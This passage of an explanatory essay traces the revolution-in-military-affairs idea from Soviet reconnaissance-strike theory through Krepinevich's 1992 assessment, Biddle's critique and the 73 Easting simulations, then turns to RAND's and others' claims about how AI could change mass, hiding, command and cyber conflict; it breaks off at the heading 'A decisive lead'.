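# The revolution in military affairs and its application to AI

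## What a revolution in military affairs is and where the idea came from

A revolution in military affairs (RMA) is a large change in how armed forces fight. It happens when they combine new technology with new organisation and new operational concepts, which are worked-out ideas of how forces will act together to achieve a military aim. The usual examples are German armoured warfare at the start of the Second World War and the aircraft carrier, both of which greatly reduced the value of forces that had looked strong a few years earlier. Soviet officers developed the modern version of the idea in the 1970s and 1980s while studying American precision weapons. A small office in the Pentagon took it up around 1990, and it shaped American defence debates for more than a decade. Writers on defence and AI governance have since applied it to AI.

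### What the Soviet General Staff saw

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies relied on massed troops to win a war in Europe, but massed troops were a good nuclear target. *The Culture of Military Innovation* (Adamsky, 2010) describes how Soviet planners tried to solve this problem. They arranged their forces in echelons, waves of formations one behind another far into the rear. The first echelon would fight so close to NATO's troops that NATO could not use tactical nuclear weapons, and would open gaps in the line. The later echelons would then drive through the gaps deep into NATO territory until the front collapsed.

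By the mid-1970s American and NATO planners understood the scheme and doubted that their defences could survive it. They did not want to match Soviet numbers, so they looked for a way to hit the later echelons before those forces reached the front. William Perry, who ran research and engineering at the Pentagon, said in 1978 that precision weapons would let the United States deter war without competing "tank for tank, missile for missile". That year DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began the Assault Breaker programme to show that missiles could destroy armoured columns well behind the front.

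Soviet theorists called this sort of system a reconnaissance-strike complex, meaning a network that joins sensors, command systems and long-range precision weapons so that a force can find targets and hit them quickly. Watts (2013), in *The Evolution of Precision Strike*, explains how Assault Breaker was meant to work. An airborne radar, Pave Mover, would scan the ground far beyond the front and pick out moving vehicles. An automated command system would pass the target to a missile unit. The missile, with a range of 100 to 120 kilometres, would fly to the column and release small guided munitions to attack the vehicles. All this had to happen within minutes because the column would keep moving. By December 1982, tests at the White Sands range in New Mexico had shown that it was feasible.

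In a reconnaissance-strike complex, the network matters more than the accuracy of the weapon. Watts cites an American F-117 stealth aircraft that hit a telephone exchange in Baghdad with one laser-guided bomb in 1991. The strike was precise, but planners had chosen a fixed building in advance, much as bomber staffs did in the Second World War. A true reconnaissance-strike complex can hit a target that nobody knew about an hour earlier.

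Soviet writers expected the long-range precision weapons in such systems to reach ten times deeper than anything on the Eastern Front in the Second World War, and to destroy a target with a single shot 60 to 90 per cent of the time. If these figures were roughly right, the second echelon would be destroyed on the roads before it could use the gaps opened by the first. The Soviet Union had also spent the decade since the late 1960s buying tanks, armoured vehicles and tactical aircraft. Its military leaders believed that these purchases had shifted the balance in Europe in their favour, and American precision weapons threatened to undo that gain.

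Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984, became the best-known advocate of this view. He turned to conventional weapons partly because he had lost faith in nuclear ones, an argument that FitzGerald (1986) traced through his writings in *Marshal Ogarkov On Modern War*. Ogarkov held that both superpowers had too many warheads for either to disarm the other with a first strike, and that any limited nuclear use would bring on the use of the whole arsenal, whereas a conventional war only "could" escalate. New conventional weapons therefore looked like a way to get decisive results without nuclear ones. In a May 1984 interview with the army newspaper *Red Star*, he predicted that the new weapons would raise the destructive potential of conventional arms "by at least an order of magnitude" and bring them close to weapons of mass destruction in effect. In *Marshal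 Ogarkov and The New Revolution in Soviet Military Affairs*, FitzGerald (1987) found that other officers treated precision weapons as equal to nuclear weapons in the tasks they could perform, their range and the targets they could attack.

These writings are better evidence of what the General Staff feared and wanted than of what American weapons could do. Assault Breaker was still a set of tests, and FitzGerald warns that Soviet authors often used accounts of "U.S. doctrine" to discuss their own present and future plans. Ogarkov lost his post in September 1984, and Western analysts said he had pressed too hard for new technology, but FitzGerald found no sign of a dispute over technology within the Soviet military. The Soviet Union never built the forces its theorists described. Its economy was failing, and it lagged the United States by as much as a decade in the digital computers that a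 reconnaissance-strike complex needs.

### Who coined the term

Soviet writers used the phrase "revolution in military affairs" before 1982, although *Signs of a Revolution* (1995), an editorial in the Air & Space Forces Association's magazine, credits Ogarkov with inventing it that year. Nikita Khrushchev announced such a revolution in 1960, and FitzGerald notes that Soviet military writing after Stalin's death was full of the "nuclear revolution in military affairs". In 1974 the CIA circulated a translation of a Soviet book titled *Scientific-Technical Progress and the Revolution in Military Affairs*. Ogarkov's contribution was to apply the established term to non-nuclear weapons, and to do so as head of the General Staff.

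By the mid-1970s Soviet theorists counted three revolutions in military affairs. Mechanised ground and air warfare had brought the first and nuclear missiles the second, and the changes they saw in electronics and precision weapons were the third. William Odom, an American general who read this literature closely, adopted the label "third revolution".

Accounts differ on what set off the third round. Andrew Krepinevich, the American officer who later wrote the Pentagon's study of the subject, attributed it partly to Soviet anxiety about a more advanced rival building systems such as Assault Breaker. Farley (2010), in *Revolution in Military Affairs and Network Centric Warfare*, points to the Yom Kippur War of 1973, after which Soviet analysts concluded that guided weapons would let both attacker and defender strike deep in the other's rear. Adamsky thinks the theory came first. In his account,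 Soviet forecasters had begun asking how scientific progress would change war before the Western programmes took shape, and then used those programmes to refine their existing answer. The date of the 1974 book supports Adamsky on the general question, but the detailed work on strike complexes came later and relied heavily on American designs.

### Marshall and the Office of Net Assessment

American intelligence agencies translated much of this material and understood the weapons in it well, but they missed the larger claim. Their forecast for the 1980s, which Adamsky quotes, was that new technology would bring "evolutionary improvements in individual systems" and that no combination of them would revolutionise warfare in the foreseeable future.

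Andrew Marshall read the Soviet writings differently. He was an economist by training who had joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US Air Force, in 1949. From 1973 he ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, with a staff of about a dozen. A net assessment is a study of a long competition between two sides, covering their habits and likely reactions as well as their weapons. The systems analysis and game theory then common in defence planning assumed that opponents weigh gains and losses rationally. Marshall's office instead studied how the rival's bureaucracies behaved and tried to work out how the balance looked to the other side. In 1982 Marshall wrote that any assessment of the strategic balance should include the best available imitation of a Soviet one, with Soviet scenarios and measures of success. The office aimed to diagnose the competition and left others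 to decide what to do about it.

Marshall's job was to reconstruct Soviet calculations, so he had to take Soviet theory seriously, but at first his office used it to find ways to put pressure on the Soviets. Marshall later recalled that, since the Soviets seemed so worried about reconnaissance-strike complexes, it made sense to invest in more of these systems to worry the Soviets further. It became pressing to know whether the theory was true only as the Cold War ended. A working group that Marshall led with the economist Charles Wolf reported in 1988 that the Soviets might well be right. In the winter of 1990–91, as American forces gathered and then fought in the Gulf, Marshall asked Krepinevich, an army officer on his staff, to find out whether they were.

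### The 1992 assessment

Krepinevich circulated his study inside the Pentagon in July 1992. The published edition, *The Military-Technical Revolution* (Krepinevich, 2002), keeps the original text and adds recollections by Krepinevich and Marshall. Unusually for Marshall's office, the study used almost no secret information and drew on expert panels that had argued over its questions, because Marshall wanted it to give the defence establishment a shared vocabulary.

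The title used the Soviet-derived name of the day, military-technical revolution (MTR). Krepinevich defined one as what happens when armed forces build new technologies into military systems, and combine those systems with innovative operational concepts and adapted organisations, so as "to alter fundamentally the character and conduct of military operations". The definition has four elements:

- technological change, such as a better engine or a faster computer;
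- military systems, the actual weapons and equipment that contain the technology;
- operational innovation, a new idea of how to use those systems together;
- organisational adaptation, meaning units, careers and chains of command that suit the new idea.

All four have to be present. Krepinevich thought that countries that missed out on past revolutions had seldom ignored the technology. More often, they had failed to develop a concept for using it or to reorganise.

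He measured a revolution by the size of the change, not its speed. Mobile armoured warfare took a generation to develop from the trench warfare of the First World War, and nuclear weapons and doctrine took ten to fifteen years. For the revolution then in progress, he forecast that military capabilities might grow "as much as an order of magnitude or more" over similar forces of the previous ten to twenty years. This forecast is hard to check because he also expected the revolution to change how people define and measure military effectiveness. The closest thing to a test came in 1993, when a Pentagon advisory panel estimated that a ton of guided bombs in the Gulf War had destroyed as many targets as 12 to 20 tons of unguided ones. A gain of that size in bombing efficiency amounts to much less than a tenfold gain in an army's overall power.

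Krepinevich expected war to become a contest between "hiders" and "finders", in which anything an enemy could see and track would be at high risk of destruction anywhere in a country. Tanks, manned aircraft, large surface warships and large satellites would slowly become less central, while small, stealthy and networked systems would become more important. He did not advise scrapping the older equipment, partly because the United States had no rival of similar strength and partly because a mixed force could still use the new methods. He also listed reasons for caution, including decoys, tunnels, bad weather and opponents who would fight as guerrillas.

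Sixteen months after the Coalition's lopsided victory in the Gulf War, Krepinevich thought the revolution had barely started. He wrote that "we may be in the early 1920s", when tanks and aircraft existed but nobody had yet shown what they could do together. American forces had needed nearly six months to connect their systems before the fighting began. They could not reliably find Iraq's mobile missile launchers or tell which targets they had destroyed. Commanders had more information than they could handle, while some units navigated with grids sketched on paper. Krepinevich compared the war to Cambrai, the 1917 battle in which the British first used tanks on a large scale.

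### German armour and the aircraft carrier

Much of the argument relied on the analogy with the 1920s, and Germany and France in 1940 show how the four elements fit together. The technology was the internal combustion engine, better aircraft design and radio. Engineers in several countries had turned it into military systems, and Krepinevich stresses that both the French and the German armies had tanks, aircraft and radios in 1940. The two armies had different concepts for using them. The Germans concentrated tanks and supporting aircraft to break through at chosen points, which made the ordinary infantry and artillery behind them more effective. The French intended to use the same kinds of equipment to fight as they had in the First World War, but more efficiently. Germany had also organised panzer divisions and corps around the tank. It did not need many of them, and most of the German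 army consisted of other kinds of unit.

Krepinevich attributes Germany's success more to its circumstances than to its inventiveness. The Treaty of Versailles had cut the German army to 100,000 men and taken away its tanks and aircraft, so it had no old stock to protect and good reason to think about mobility. It also expected to lose if it fought another long war. The British had led the world in tanks in 1918 and had some of the best theorists of armoured warfare, but they hoped to stay out of another land war on the Continent. They never made the organisational change, so they gained very little from the three elements they had.

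At sea, the United States and Japan both saw that carrier aircraft could strike far beyond the range of a battleship's guns, and both built their fleets and methods around carriers. American officers judged a carrier by the number of sorties it could launch. The British had invented carrier aviation, but the Royal Air Force controlled the aircraft and the navy thought of them mainly as scouts for its battleships. Naval war changed as completely as land war did. The tactics of Jutland in 1916, where lines of battleships tried to cross each other's path, were useless at Midway in 1942. Yet neither the Americans nor the Japanese came close to the dominance Germany had on land between 1939 and 1942, because each faced an opponent that had made the same change.

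From cases like these Krepinevich drew four patterns of who gains:

| What the rivals do | Example | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| All are slow to see what the new systems can do | American Civil War | Nobody gains a major advantage, although war is changing |
| One adapts and the others do not | Germany on land, 1939–42 | The one that adapts wins a decisive advantage |
| Several adapt together | US and Japanese carriers | All become far more effective, and none dominates |
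| The payoff is obvious to everyone from the start | Nuclear weapons | A race begins quickly among those able to compete |

Even a real revolution does not necessarily favour whoever starts it, and a lead can be short. Soviet armour fought the Germans to a standstill at Kursk in 1943. Watts notes that by 1944 the US Army had a higher density of motorised forces working with aircraft than the Germans.

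### From "military-technical" to "military affairs"

Soon after the assessment, the Pentagon switched from "military-technical revolution" to "revolution in military affairs" because some readers thought the first term meant only a revolution in technology, which was the opposite of Krepinevich's point. Both terms were Soviet, and Krepinevich came to prefer "military revolution", partly to avoid the Soviet associations.

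Hundley's *Past Revolutions, Future Transformations* (RAND, 1999) gave the most demanding of the later definitions, requiring a paradigm shift that makes a core skill of a dominant military obsolete, creates a new core skill, or does both. Some of its historical findings were awkward for the Pentagon, which had commissioned it. Hundley found that dominant powers rarely bring about revolutions, which the United States, the dominant power of the 1990s, was deliberately trying to do. The study also found that there have probably been as many failures as successes, and that doubts about a revolution's military value often last until a battle settles them.

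### From hypothesis to programme

Marshall still treated the revolution as a hypothesis. In May 1995 he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that his office was investigating whether a military revolution would transform war "over the next twenty to fifty years". He expected long-range precision strike to dominate much of warfare, and early superiority in information to become as valuable as air superiority had been. Others moved faster. Five Pentagon task forces were studying the RMA within about a year of the assessment, and in 1997 the department accepted in its main planning review that the revolution existed and urged the services to transform themselves to suit it.

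The version that caught on was network-centric warfare, a label the US Navy's Arthur Cebrowski popularised in 1998. Its central claim was that linking sensors, commanders and weapons in one network would let forces share a picture of the battlefield and act on it faster than an enemy could. The idea closely resembled the reconnaissance-strike complex but emphasised shared information more than long-range weapons. Donald Rumsfeld, defense secretary from 2001, then pursued "transformation", which a book review of Adamsky's study describes as a series of major operational, organisational and budgetary changes to the Defense Department and the armed services. NATO set up a command for transformation in 2003.

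Marshall and Krepinevich had insisted that concepts and organisation mattered at least as much as equipment. Adamsky argues that this point was neglected in the "techno-euphoria" after the Gulf War, and blames the American military's long-standing habit of looking to technology for answers. The bombing figures give his complaint some support. Guided weapons rose from about 8 per cent of those used in the air campaign of 1991 to about 65 per cent in the invasion of Iraq in 2003. But according to CSBA's *The Likely Future Course of the Revolution in Military Affairs* (2010), a study for the Pentagon from the think tank that Krepinevich had directed, this growth had more to do with improving how traditional organisations already fought than with finding new ways to fight. American forces had also not yet faced an enemy with its own precision weapons and targeting networks. By 2008, during the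 wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, very few people in the American security establishment were thinking much about RMAs or transformation.

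## Biddle and other critics on whether technology transforms war

Many American officials came to believe in the revolution because so few Coalition soldiers died in the 1991 Gulf War. The Coalition sent 795,000 troops against an Iraqi army of several hundred thousand and lost 240 of them, fewer than one in 3,000. In *Victory Misunderstood*, the defence analyst Stephen Biddle (1996) set out to explain why the losses were so low. He pointed out that Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967 had been more than ten times higher, and Germany's in Poland and France in 1939–40 more than twenty times higher. The best published forecast of Coalition casualties was too high by a factor of three, and most were off by a factor of more than ten.

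### Why so few Coalition soldiers died

Most accounts credited American technology. In one version, six weeks of bombing destroyed the Iraqi army's equipment and morale before the ground attack. Biddle replied that about 2,000 Iraqi tanks and 2,100 other armoured vehicles survived the bombing. The Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, had lost less than a quarter of its tanks and fought back when American forces reached it. In another version, the American M1A1 tank won the ground war because its thermal sights could detect targets' heat through dust and darkness. But the US Marines attacked mainly in 1960s tanks without these sights and lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, M1A1 units almost always lost to a highly practised American "opposing force" that played an enemy with Soviet tanks.

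Sceptics of the revolution argued that the Coalition's losses were low because the Iraqis were outnumbered, incompetent or unwilling to fight. Many conscripts on the border did surrender at once. At Medina Ridge, however, a Republican Guard brigade defended a prepared position against an American force of about the same size, and the Americans destroyed its armour without losing a soldier. Biddle accepted that the Iraqis fought badly, but so had the Italians in North Africa in 1941 and the Arab armies in 1967, and their opponents still lost soldiers at ten or more times the Coalition's rate. This comparison is only suggestive because, as Biddle admitted, gaps in skill are hard to measure.

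Biddle's own explanation was that new technology and the gap in skill between the two sides multiplied each other's effect. Western armies dig their tanks into the ground, but the Republican Guard piled loose sand around its tanks, which gave away their positions from thousands of metres off and gave no protection. American crews saw their shells pass through both the sand and the vehicle behind it. The same mistake would have done limited harm against infantry with short-range machine guns, but it was fatal against a tank that could hit with its first shot at 3,000 metres. Iraqi mistakes also increased the effect of air power. After weeks of bombing, Iraqi crews had learned to shelter away from their vehicles, and when their outposts failed to warn them of the ground attack, many tanks were empty as the Americans arrived.

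### Refighting the battle of 73 Easting

Biddle tested the idea using an unusually detailed record of one battle. On 26 February 1991, part of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment drove through a sandstorm into a Republican Guard brigade near a map line called 73 Easting. The Americans destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and lost one of their own to Iraqi fire. Researchers later surveyed the ground, interviewed participants and reconstructed the battle minute by minute. Analysts then simulated it in Janus, an Army computer program that models individual weapons.

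The American force had 68 armoured vehicles. Biddle reported runs that varied two Iraqi mistakes (badly prepared positions and the failure to give warning) and two American advantages (thermal sights and the control of the air that kept Iraqi crews out of their vehicles). One run made the American advance clumsier.

| Run | Iraqi mistakes | American advantages | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
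| Base case | Poor positions, no warning | Thermal sights, air supremacy | 2 |
| A | Neither | Thermal sights, air supremacy | Almost 50 |
| B | No warning | Thermal sights, air supremacy | 5 |
| C | Poor positions | Thermal sights, air supremacy | About 2 |
| D | Poor positions | Air supremacy only | 39 |
| E | Poor positions, no warning | Air supremacy only | 16 |
| F | Poor positions, no warning | Neither | 40 |
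| G | Poor positions, no warning | Thermal sights, air supremacy, but a strung-out formation | More than 25 |

In run A, the Iraqi tanks waited below ground level and moved up to fire only when their crews saw the Americans. In a sandstorm, the crews could see them only at short range, so the tanks stayed hidden from American thermal sights until then. American losses rose from 2 vehicles to almost 50, and Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30. Correcting only one of the two mistakes barely helped the Iraqis, because the Americans could exploit either one alone.

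The table also shows why Biddle rejected the idea that the effects of technology and skill simply add up. The value of the Americans' thermal sights depended on which mistakes the Iraqis made. When the Iraqis made both mistakes, the Americans lost 14 more vehicles without the sights than with them (the base case against run E). When the Iraqis' only mistake was preparing their positions badly, the Americans lost 37 more (C against D).

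Janus gives every crew American standards of shooting and teamwork unless the analyst changes them, so run A describes an Iraqi army that was much more skilled than the real one, as well as better dug in. The figure for run A also depends on how the tanks dig in. When the Army modelled Iraqi tanks in simpler pits that left their turrets exposed throughout, the results were much closer to those for a defence that had corrected only some of its mistakes. The simulations support Biddle's claim that skill and technology interact, but they are weaker evidence of how many vehicles the Americans would have lost to a competent enemy.

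Biddle concluded that new weapons widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but change little when two skilled armies meet. Future wars should therefore vary more in their results, with some easy victories and some hard fights. For this reason, Biddle opposed paying for new weapons by cutting training.

### The 1997 replies

Four analysts replied in the journal *International Security*, and Biddle answered them point by point in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997). Daryl Press argued that either skill or technology would have been enough on its own. At Burqan, Marines with older equipment repelled an Iraqi counterattack without losses. Press took this as proof that skill was enough. At Wadi al Batin, American tanks won at close range, and Press thought their armour made them nearly invulnerable there.

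Biddle answered that the Marines at Burqan were mostly defending, which usually brings fewer losses than attacking a prepared position. At Wadi al Batin, at least 76 Iraqi tanks firing from stationary positions at very short range scored between 4 and 11 hits, so the battle did not test the M1A1s against a skilled defence. Those hits still knocked out four M1A1s, so the tanks were not invulnerable. Biddle also objected that Press was explaining a one-sided victory, which is common in history, rather than a loss rate lower than any before it.

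The reply did lead Biddle to clarify the theory. Biddle suspected that the Coalition would have done about as well if the Iraqis had owned American equipment and used it as badly as they used their own. On this view, the technology of 1991 mattered because it made mistakes so damaging, whichever side had more of it.

The other critics gave more credit to air power. In *The Linkage of Air and Ground Power in the Future of Conflict*, Keaney (1997) argued that bombing had left the Iraqis unable to fight properly. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts argued the same in an article that also stressed "situation awareness", meaning how well each side understood what was happening around it. Biddle replied that the Iraqi army, supposedly pinned down, had moved about five divisions into the Americans' path after the ground war began. Iraqi troops had shown the same poor skills against Iran in the 1980s,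 when they faced no serious threat from the air. This is good evidence that bombing did not create the incompetence, though Biddle agreed that bombing made its effects worse.

Mahnken and Watts also disagreed with Biddle about the burden of proof. They wrote that his account could not rule out technology-driven changes in warfare in the coming years. Biddle had said the same in 1996, but he thought that people who predict a radical break should supply the evidence for it. If they can excuse every failed prediction by saying that the revolution's real form is still unknown, nobody can test their claim or plan around it.

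### The modern system

Biddle developed the argument into a general theory of land warfare in *Military Power* (2006), first published in 2004. It centres on force employment, Biddle's term for the doctrine and tactics by which an army uses its weapons and troops. By 1914, artillery and machine guns could kill almost anyone who crossed open ground in a mass. Over the next four years the armies of the First World War worked out a set of methods for surviving this firepower while still attacking and defending. Biddle calls these methods the modern system. Its main parts are:

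- cover and concealment, which means using dug positions, buildings, vegetation and folds in the ground to stay out of sight and out of the line of fire;
- dispersion into small units, which find their own way forward because a straight line of troops cannot follow the terrain;
- suppression, or firing at defenders to keep their heads down while other troops move;
- combined arms, in which infantry, tanks and artillery make up for each other's weaknesses;
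- depth and reserves, so that an attacker who breaks the front line runs into more positions and a counterattack.

These methods make better weapons less effective because a gun's range and accuracy matter only if its crew can find a target. Tripling a gun's range helps little against soldiers its crew can't see until they are close. As weapons improve, an army that moves in the open suffers much heavier losses, while the losses of an army that has mastered the modern system rise slowly.

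Many armies have not mastered what Biddle calls the "modern system" because it requires junior leaders to make their own decisions under fire, scattered units to coordinate, and everyone to train extensively. Rulers who fear a coup may also prefer officers who are less capable and less independent.

Biddle tested the theory with three battles, a statistical analysis and further simulations. In March 1918, German troops using the new methods broke through badly handled British defences and advanced about 40 miles, without any great advantage in equipment. In Operation Goodwood in July 1944, a German force with only 230 tanks destroyed 500 British and Canadian ones. The third case was the Gulf War. Biddle's figures for three successful attacks fit the idea of a wedge. The Germans in 1918 lost men at a rate at least ten times that of the Israelis in 1967, whose rate was more than ten times the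 Coalition's in 1991. Each attacker was more skilled than its enemy, and attackers' loss rates fell as weapons improved. But the three wars also differed in many other ways. The theory covers only land battles between substantial forces, so it does not address aircraft carriers or nuclear weapons, two of the strongest examples of a revolution.

Biddle then looked at the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which supporters of transformation attributed to American speed, precision and awareness of the battlefield. Drawing on 176 interviews with people from both sides, Biddle found that Iraqi weakness may have been just as necessary. In one battalion of 520 men, 90 had deserted before the bombing started. Iraqi paramilitaries charged tanks in the open, and the regime kept its best units out of the cities, where they would have been hardest to defeat. Iraq's oil industry and bridges survived largely because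 the Iraqis made little effort to destroy them. Biddle could not find any Iraqi unit that had used cover well, so the war does not allow a direct comparison between skilled and unskilled defenders. Afghanistan comes closer, because al-Qaeda's foreign fighters hid better than the Afghan Taliban in 2001–02 and suffered less from the same American air power.

### Gray's doubts about strategy

Even if new technology makes an army much better at winning battles, the advantage may not last or may not help in the wars a country fights. The British-American strategist Colin Gray raised this objection in a 1996 article, which Wirtz (2025) reassesses in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare*. Gray expected any method's success to prompt opponents to look for ways around it. He thought rivals could copy the technology quickly because much of it came from commercial firms, and that a force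 relying on superior information would be in trouble whenever it lost its data. He also thought the Pentagon was preparing to fight a better Desert Storm when many observers expected guerrilla wars and insurgencies.

Wirtz judges that much of Gray's criticism was prescient. After 2001 the United States built a reconnaissance-strike complex with a limited global reach, but used much of it to hunt individual terrorists and small groups. Precision weapons could not counter the religious or political ideas that motivated these opponents. Yet Gray allowed that information technology might change how armies fight, and Wirtz describes the spread of drones as the next phase of the revolution that Soviet theorists identified in the 1970s. Gray's objections are therefore compatible with a real revolution, but not with the expectation that it will bring lasting superiority or suit every kind of war.

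### The cost of a mistaken bet

The US Army reorganised itself around an expected revolution in the 1950s. It believed that tactical nuclear weapons, small enough to use on the battlefield, would decide the next war. *The Case for Caution* (Plummer, 2025), which argues against reorganising the American military around AI too early, describes how the Army scrapped its regiments and built "Pentomic" divisions of five battle groups each, meant to spread out and survive nuclear attack. The Army also changed its chains of command, supply system and doctrine to match.

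Nuclear weapons proved politically unusable and very hard to fit into a ground battle. The battle groups were too small to fight for long, and their scattered command posts struggled to direct them. By Plummer's account, the experiment took nearly a decade and left the Army less ready for the missions it actually had. The design might have worked better in the nuclear war it was meant for, but that war never came, and the Army had given up much of its ability to fight other kinds of war.

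### Jumps or continuous change

Defenders of the RMA can answer that much of this criticism misses the original idea, since Krepinevich's 1992 definition already required new concepts and new organisation. This is a fair defence of Krepinevich, but an army can have all four of his elements and still be wrong about the war it will fight. The US Army made this kind of mistake with the Pentomic division, even though it wrote new concepts and created new organisations for it.

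The reply also does not refute Biddle, who doubted that the Gulf War showed a revolution "with or without doctrinal change". He and Krepinevich both think that how an army uses its weapons matters a great deal, but they disagree about whether the methods that matter are new. Krepinevich expected the old methods to lose much of their value, as those of the battleship did after the aircraft carrier arrived. Biddle thinks that the methods of 1918 still decide land battles, and that better weapons have made them more important.

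Part of the remaining dispute comes from definitions. Michael Vickers and Robert Martinage, whom Wirtz quotes, define RMAs as "periods of discontinuous change" that make existing ways of fighting obsolete or secondary. Krepinevich judged a revolution by its size, so even a steady increase in range and accuracy could count as one. Watts (1996), a defender of the RMA idea, thought in *Doctrine, Technology, and War* that the enduring links between doctrine, technology and war would limit how far warfare could change, even if the revolution proved real.

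Whether warfare changes continuously or by jumps is still a factual question. If it has changed continuously since 1918, skilled armies that hide, disperse and combine their arms should keep surviving against better weapons by adjusting gradually. If it changes by jumps, even such an army should at some point lose heavily to an opponent that fights in a new way. The Gulf War could not settle the question because the Iraqis had not mastered the older methods. A better test needs two capable armies, which is one reason Biddle and his critics have since turned to Ukraine.

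## Three claims about what AI will do to military power

Writers who think AI will transform military power disagree about how. Some expect armed forces to need different weapons and ways of fighting. Others expect the country with the most advanced AI to gain a decisive advantage over its rivals, perhaps within a few years. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) compares AI to electricity, which changed almost everything armed forces did, but over decades.

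### A new way of fighting

In the RAND Corporation report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) examine four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and attack against defence in cyberspace. They ask what would happen to each if AI became so capable that human intelligence was no longer a constraint. They conclude that American forces should look for ways to use AI that rely on "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience".

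The emphasis on mass goes against decades of American practice, in which the Pentagon has preferred small numbers of expensive weapons. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, a summary of the RAND report, explains why AI might make large numbers of cheaper weapons the better choice. An autonomous aircraft needs no cockpit, ejection seat, life support or trained pilot. An air force can also store such aircraft for years, like missiles, and test them occasionally, so it can afford many more of them.

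Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon under President Biden, uses the term "precise mass" for large numbers of cheap weapons that are also accurate. In *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, a ChinaTalk interview, he attributes precise mass to advances in AI and manufacturing and to the spread of basic precision guidance. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, said in the same interview that average Ukrainian drone pilots hit their targets perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the time, while drones that steer themselves on the final approach hit more than 80 per cent of the time.

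The RAND authors illustrate the value of numbers with Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War. One side in their example has 300 very capable autonomous fighters, and the other has 950 simpler ones. Each of the 300 is nine times as lethal, meaning that it shoots down enemy aircraft at nine times the rate. If A and B are the numbers still flying on each side, and a and b are the lethality of one aircraft on each side, the losses follow two equations:

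dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

The quantity aA² − bB² therefore stays constant throughout the battle, so the side with the higher value of lethality times the square of its numbers wins. Numbers are squared because each extra aircraft adds firepower and also gives the enemy another target to destroy.

The 300 superior fighters have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000. The 950 simpler ones have a strength of 950², or 902,500. The larger force wins with about 304 aircraft left, the square root of the 92,500 difference in strength. It loses about 646 aircraft to destroy 300, or a little over two for one, although the superior fighters would start with a nine-to-one advantage if the numbers were equal.

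The result is close. With 900 simple aircraft the battle would be a draw, and a lethality advantage of slightly more than ten to one would reverse the outcome. It also depends on the law's assumptions. Every aircraft must be able to fire at any enemy aircraft, and must move on to a new target as soon as it destroys one. Lethality stays constant, nobody hides or retreats, and no reinforcements arrive. Changing how the two forces meet changes the winner:

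| How the forces meet | Winner | Aircraft left |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, with everyone in range | The 950 simple aircraft | About 304 |
| The simple aircraft arrive in two separate waves of 475 | The 300 superior aircraft | About 200 |
| Only in one-to-one duels | The 300 superior aircraft | About 194 |

The cheap force therefore has to arrive together and find its targets, which requires good planning and communications. An enemy can jam those communications. Horowitz suggests that one person might oversee about 50 weapons that never communicate with each other, because the enemy could jam or hack any signal between them.

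The ninefold figure comes from the Messerschmitt Me 262, a German jet fighter of the Second World War, which had roughly that advantage over the American P-51D Mustang. The RAND paper says this is probably as large an advantage as any side can get against a sophisticated opponent. A comparison of two aircraft is weak evidence for such a limit. American troops did far better than nine to one at 73 Easting, but the Iraqi army was not a sophisticated opponent.

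The larger force must also be affordable. The 950 simple drones would cost less than the superior aircraft only if each superior aircraft cost more than about 3.2 times as much as a simple one. ScienceBlog reports an estimate that a Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. But the J-20 carries a pilot, while the superior aircraft in the example are autonomous and would save money in the same ways as the simple ones, so the estimate doesn't show whether they would cost more than 3.2 times as much.

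#### Hiding, command and cyber conflict

The RAND report returns to the contest between hiders and finders that Krepinevich described in 1992, and it gives the hiders a better chance than many people expect. AI could direct large numbers of decoys, generate false radio traffic and move troops when no satellite is overhead. The report calls such systems "fog of war machines". They would be meant to give the enemy so many plausible targets that it could not pick out the real ones in time.

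One argument for this view is that combining data from many sensors is an NP-hard problem, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. But an approximate answer may be good enough to aim a missile, which weakens the argument. The RAND paper's stronger argument is that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information that nobody has collected. In *Hyperwar*, Scharre expects AI to make hiding increasingly difficult, and therefore to make camouflage, deception and decoys more valuable. The two accounts agree on what armies should invest in but disagree on who is likely to have the advantage.

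The RAND paper predicts less change in command. In mission command, senior officers set the objective and local units decide how to achieve it. This would still be needed even if one very capable AI system could direct everybody, because troops at the front know things that headquarters does not, and vice versa. More capable AI at either level does not remove this gap, especially when the enemy is cutting communications. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues for more radical change, in which AI shortens decisions from days to minutes and much smaller staffs replace the present ones. An army could adopt these smaller staffs and keep mission command, because the CSIS proposal mainly concerns how headquarters works.

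In cyber conflict, attackers now have an advantage because they need only one flaw in millions of lines of code, while defenders have to protect all of it. According to the RAND paper, AI could help defenders by writing software with fewer flaws. Yet an attacker who took control of the AI guarding a network could gain access to all of it. The benefit is also clearest for new software, whereas armed forces rely on a lot of old code that both sides can search for flaws. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reviews the arguments on each side and does not conclude whether AI will favour attackers or defenders.

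The RAND paper predicts that armed forces that only add AI to their existing methods will lose to those that rethink how they fight. This is close to Krepinevich's view that technology needs new concepts and organisation. *The Art of Swarming* (Jensen, 2026) applies the same condition to drones. Cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to gather troops for an attack, and Jensen argues that drone swarms can make attacks possible again if commanders have a clear operational concept for using them.

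The RAND paper assumes that intelligence is no longer scarce. This makes it possible to ask how AI might eventually change warfare without first settling how good AI will become, but the findings give little guidance on timing, or on what happens if one country gets such AI well before another.

### A decisive lead

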